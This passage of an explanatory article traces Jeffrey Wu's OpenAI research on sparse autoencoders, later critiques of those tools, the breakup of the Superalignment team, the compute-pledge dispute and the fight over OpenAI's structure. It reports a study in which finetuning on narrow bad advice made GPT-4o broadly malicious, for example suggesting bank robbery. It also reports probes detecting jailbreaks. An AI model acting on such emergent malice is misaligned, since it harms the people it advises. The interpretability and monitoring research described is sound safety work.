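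Earlier autoencoders didn't fix k. They kept most latents at zero by adding a penalty to the loss, λ times the sum of the activations. The penalty also shrinks the latents that should be active. In the example, with λ = 1, the best value for the third latent falls from 5.8 to 5.3, which makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers also had to find the right λ by trial and error. TopK avoids both problems, and its reconstructions were better than the older design's at the same number of active latents. But it uses exactly k latents for every token, even when fewer would be enough, which the researchers thought was probably not ideal.

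Large autoencoders also had dead latents, which stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not activated in 10 million tokens. Without steps to prevent this, up to 90% of the latents died. Anthropic had trained an autoencoder with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive.

Two changes solved most of this problem. Each latent's encoder direction is set to match its decoder direction at the start of training, as in the example above. An additional loss term trains a few hundred dead latents to reconstruct the part of x that the live latents left out, which increases the computation by about 10%. In the largest autoencoder, only 7% of the latents were dead.

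### The GPT-4 run and Wu's part in it

That autoencoder had 16 million latents, and the researchers trained it on GPT-4's activity over 40 billion tokens. To see how much it captured, they ran GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the real activity at that layer. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute.

The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older measure. That measure sets zero at the performance of a model with the layer's activity deleted, which ruins the predictions so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The comparison with compute is more realistic. It is also more discouraging for anyone who hopes to audit a model by its latents, because the autoencoder missed whatever makes up the difference between GPT-4 and a model with a tenth of its compute.

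Larger autoencoders reconstructed better, and the improvement was regular enough for the researchers to fit with a formula. The formula fitted much better when it included a constant term for error that no number of latents would remove. The researchers suggested that some of the activity may be unstructured noise, or have a structure that sparse latents do not capture. Larger language models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error.

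Besides managing the core researchers, Wu studied what happens when one switches off single latents, according to the paper's contribution statement. For each latent active at a token, this meant removing it and recording the change in GPT-2's score for every possible next token, at that position and later ones, 16 in all. To measure how concentrated the changes are, the paper uses

(sum of the absolute changes)² / (sum of the squared changes)

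If the whole effect falls equally on m entries, the formula gives m. For the latents, the result was 10–14% of all entries, compared with 60% for single numbers in the residual stream. Switching off a latent therefore has a fairly specific effect, as one would expect if the latent represented something the model uses. The pattern weakened as the number of active latents approached the width of the residual stream.

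Wu and Cathy Yeh also looked for latents that matter for safety. They wrote a prompt, chose some next tokens of interest, and used gradients to estimate how much each latent contributed to them. In a GPT-2 autoencoder with 131,072 latents, they quickly found latents for profanity and for child sexual content. Forcing the profanity latent to negative values made GPT-2 swear significantly less, although it still copied some swear words from the prompt. Wu wrote the code for the public website where anyone can browse the latents, including those of GPT-4.

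Gao and colleagues acknowledged that many of the latents, especially in GPT-4, still activated on passages that did not fit any single concept. They had also trained only on stretches of 64 tokens, which may have been too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. And they had no good way to catch over-broad explanations at this scale. The "don't stop" problem gets worse as latents become more specific, and checking precision with GPT-4 was too expensive, so they used a cheaper method that describes latents by short patterns of tokens.

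### Sparse autoencoders since 2024

Wu co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field with about thirty authors. The review lists limits of sparse dictionary methods, the family that includes sparse autoencoders, and cites the 10% figure from the GPT-4 run as evidence of how much the reconstructions lose. The methods are also expensive to apply to large models, and they break down a network's activity without explaining the mechanisms that produce it. The review includes a disclaimer that not every author holds every view in it, so it is weak evidence of Wu's own views.

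Soon afterwards, researchers began to ask whether sparse autoencoders do anything useful that simpler tools cannot. The obvious alternative is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect one concept in a model's activity. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 113 datasets. For each dataset, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data, then measured it on test data. They chose probes that used the autoencoders' latents for 14 datasets, but including these probes among the options slightly lowered average performance on the test data. The probes also gave no overall advantage when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, where the researchers had expected readable latents to help.

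At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried a task closer to safety work: detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks that were absent from the training data. Linear probes were nearly perfect. A single latent could not fit even the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to make research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but to keep using them as a tool. The autoencoders had helped the team notice accidental formatting differences between its harmful and harmless examples.

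A more basic doubt is whether the standard scores show that an autoencoder has learned anything. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders in which they had fixed some components at random values, or held them close to random. These handicapped versions nearly matched the normal ones:

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
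| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The usual scores are therefore poor evidence that the trained latents are meaningful, though this doesn't prove that they are meaningless. To test autoencoders against a known answer, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activity from 3,200 features. The TopK design recovered 43% of the features and three newer designs recovered 7–9%, although all four reconstructed the activity equally well. This supports Gao and colleagues' choice of TopK. However, Korznikov's team gave each autoencoder the right number of latents and of active features, which nobody knows for a real model, and even TopK recovered mainly the most frequent features.

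Comparisons between designs may be unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the field's standard test suite and found two measures on which autoencoders scored worse the longer they trained. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished slight variants of one design. The most reliable measure was derived from the 113 datasets.

In the tests against linear probes, the researchers knew which concept they wanted and had labelled examples of it. Sparse autoencoders should be more useful when nobody knows what to look for, and the best evidence for that comes from OpenAI. Finetuning a model on bad advice in one narrow area can make it malicious in general. For example, after training on wrong answers about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré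 la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for what had changed inside the model. They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after such finetuning, and added each one to the original model's activity to see its effect. Ten of them controlled the misalignment especially strongly.

The most effective of these latents represents what the researchers called a toxic persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from models that had become misaligned suppressed that behaviour. Its activity also distinguished the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones, sometimes before ordinary tests of the models' answers showed a problem. Wang and colleagues interpreted the ten latents by reading the passages that activated them most and by using the May 2023 explanation method, with OpenAI's newer model o3 writing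 the explanations.

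## The end of the team and Wu's departure

In practice, the Superalignment team lost one of its two leaders less than five months after OpenAI announced it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return, Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part, and Altman was back within days. According to Kahn (2024), in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Sutskever gave up his board seat and never returned to work. Despite some reports that he was leading the team remotely, people familiar with its work told Kahn that he had no part in directing it after Thanksgiving. Leike was therefore in effect running the team alone when the weak-to-strong paper, with Sutskever as an author,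 came out that December.

### May 2024

The team had begun to lose researchers too. William Saunders, who had led the neuron project with Wu, left OpenAI early in 2024. The company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of Wu's co-authors on the weak-to-strong paper, reportedly for leaking information. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned in April. He told the news site Vox that he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

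On Tuesday 14 May, Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and Leike wrote "I resigned" within hours. Sutskever made no public complaint. In a statement quoted by Hetzner (2024) in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI and that he was going to work on something that mattered to him personally. He later founded the start-up Safe Superintelligence.

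Leike's last day was Thursday, and on Friday 17 May he explained why he had left in a series of posts on X. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point (Popular Science, *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*). He said that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. They were sometimes short of compute, he said, and the research had become harder and harder to do. He ended by urging OpenAI's employees to act with the gravity their work deserved, and told them he was counting on them to change the culture (Goldman, 2024).

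Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They wanted a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". In Kahn's account, they did not address the complaint about compute. Kahn took them to favour testing models in development over theoretical approaches to future ones. That contrast doesn't fit the team's work very well, since the weak-to-strong experiments and the sparse autoencoders were both empirical studies of models OpenAI already had. The work was unusual because it prepared for a system that did not exist yet, and a company that plans its safety work around the next release has less reason to fund that.

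Bloomberg reported on the same Friday that OpenAI had dissolved the team. The company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them, and said publicly that it had moved them into its broader research arm. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes was open to the change but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Wu had published alignment research at OpenAI for years before Superalignment existed, so there was a precedent for doing the work without a separate team. But the July plan had a four-year deadline and a reserved share of compute, and both are harder to defend once the researchers are spread across groups with other goals.

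John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, took over alignment and, as head of alignment science, joined a new committee that advised the board on safety and security. In August he left for Anthropic, where Leike was already working (Fortune, 2024). Schulman said he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He denied leaving because of a lack of support, and wrote that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area", according to TMTPost's *OpenAI President, Two Other Leaders Leave*. This is hard to reconcile with Leike's account, unless Schulman was mainly describing the months after the team was disbanded.

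### What became of the 20% pledge

Journalists have been able to check, at least roughly, the part of Leike's complaint that concerns compute. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never gave it the 20% of its compute that it had promised in July 2023. The company divided its compute among groups every quarter, and the team's regular share was far smaller than that. Researchers who needed more between rounds could ask for "flex" capacity, but OpenAI's leadership routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals. The sources said that others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

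Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on what it had promised. One source said the team never learned how the company meant to calculate the 20%. The pledge covered four years, and the source gave several ways to read it:

- OpenAI would provide 20% in each of the four years.
- It would provide 5% a year, which adds up to 20%. At a steady pace, the team would have received about 4% in the ten months before it broke up.
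- It would provide 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. That would leave 14–17% for the final year.

All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. That breaks the pledge on the most generous reading, but not necessarily on the others. In April 2026 the New Yorker reported, according to Tech Brew's summary, that the team had received only around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. If that is a share of the same total, the team was well behind even the steady pace of 5% a year. It would have been on schedule only if OpenAI had meant to deliver nearly all the compute at the end of the pledge period, and OpenAI dissolved the team three years before then.

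The pledge was not only for Leike's team, so OpenAI could still have kept it by spending the compute on alignment elsewhere. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute started. Five said that access got worse after the fight over Altman's job. They said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If so, Sutskever's standing had not secured the compute either, and his quarrel with Altman explains less of the shortage than it seems to. All the sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or company shares, so readers cannot judge how close each was to the decisions.

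It is also unclear how much the compute shortage affected Wu. One source told Kahn that it had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, but Kahn does not say which ones. The team did have enough compute for the GPT-4 run, the largest in the sparse autoencoder project.

### Wu leaves

Wu stayed at OpenAI for about two months after the team ended. The sparse autoencoder paper appeared in June 2024, and he left in July, nearly six years after joining.

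In *Exodus at OpenAI*, published on 26 August, Goldman (2024) named Wu among the safety researchers who had recently left. Her list also included Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who were, like Wu, primary authors on the weak-to-strong paper, and Steven Bills, first author on the neuron paper. Both lines of the team's research in which Wu had a documented part had therefore lost several of their main contributors.

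Goldman's figures came from Kokotajlo, who estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left. His count is rough, since he had left in April himself, and it covers more people than the Superalignment team. Kokotajlo did not think the departures were coordinated and described them as people "individually giving up" as the company concentrated on products. He said some of those who remained had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. In October OpenAI broke up its AGI readiness team, another group concerned with the long term, when the senior adviser Miles Brundage resigned.

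Wu does not appear to have explained publicly why he left. Kokotajlo suspected that many of those who resigned shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for what would follow, but he said he could not speak for all of them. Leike's reasons are equally weak evidence of Wu's, even though the two had worked together for years.

Wu has not given his reasons for leaving, and OpenAI's exit agreements are probably not why he hasn't. Until May 2024, the company required people who left to sign an agreement not to criticize it. Anyone who broke the agreement, or even acknowledged that it existed, could lose shares they had already earned. After Vox revealed these terms, Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Wu left two months later, and by September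 he was criticizing OpenAI in the press.

### Who should control OpenAI

Wu's public criticism was about the company's structure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money but capped their returns. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors. In September 2024, news organizations reported that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company.

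Wu told Vox that month that the nonprofit had been disempowered, and that AI companies will by default be incentivized to disregard some costs and risks. Economists' standard explanation for such incentives is that a company keeps the profit from a new product, while other people bear much of the harm if something goes wrong. A nonprofit with a duty to humanity and the power to overrule the business could in principle correct for that, but its duty would have little effect if it had lost that power.

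Wu and eleven other former employees made a fuller version of the case on 11 April 2025, when they asked a federal court in California to let them be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who cofounded the company and now owns a competitor, xAI, accused it of betraying its nonprofit mission. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, filed the request with an amicus brief, which offers a court information or arguments from people who are not parties to the lawsuit. The twelve included Saunders and Kokotajlo, and most had worked in AI safety, alignment or policy (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*).

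They objected to a plan OpenAI had announced in December 2024. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, which is supposed to balance profit against a public purpose, and would take over operational control. The nonprofit would keep only shares. NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case* quotes the twelve's argument that the nonprofit would "fundamentally violate its mission" if it agreed to give up its controlling role.

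Their most concrete argument concerned OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with another safety-minded project and help it instead if that project gets close to AGI first. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* explains that the twelve expected shareholders, if they were in control, to push OpenAI to catch up with the rival instead, perhaps by cutting corners on safety. The credibility of the commitment therefore depends on who can enforce it.

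They also argued that OpenAI had used its nonprofit structure to recruit people, especially those worried about safety, and that some had turned down offers from Google or Anthropic because of it. Todor Markov, another of the twelve, went further in his own declaration, calling Altman "a person of low integrity" and accusing him of lying to employees about what he had known of the exit agreements. There is no evidence that Wu shares this opinion of Altman. The brief also doesn't show that its signatories sided with Musk more generally. Markov wrote on X that it had nothing to do with Musk, and he told Goldman that he stood to lose a lot of money if the lawsuit succeeded, because much of his savings was in OpenAI shares.

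OpenAI answered that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. It added that Anthropic and xAI were already public benefit corporations. The statement did not address the former employees' claim, which was that the nonprofit would lose control, not that it would disappear.

The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to admit the brief. She was deciding points of law raised by motions to dismiss parts of the case, and she found that the brief's factual assertions did not help her decide them. She did not rule on whether those assertions were true.

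After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI's board later announced in *Evolving OpenAI’s Structure* that the nonprofit would retain control after all. The company completed its conversion in October 2025, which left the nonprofit with a 26% stake. Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit's control was also much weaker than before. Musk lost his case on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late, so the jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk said on X that he would appeal.
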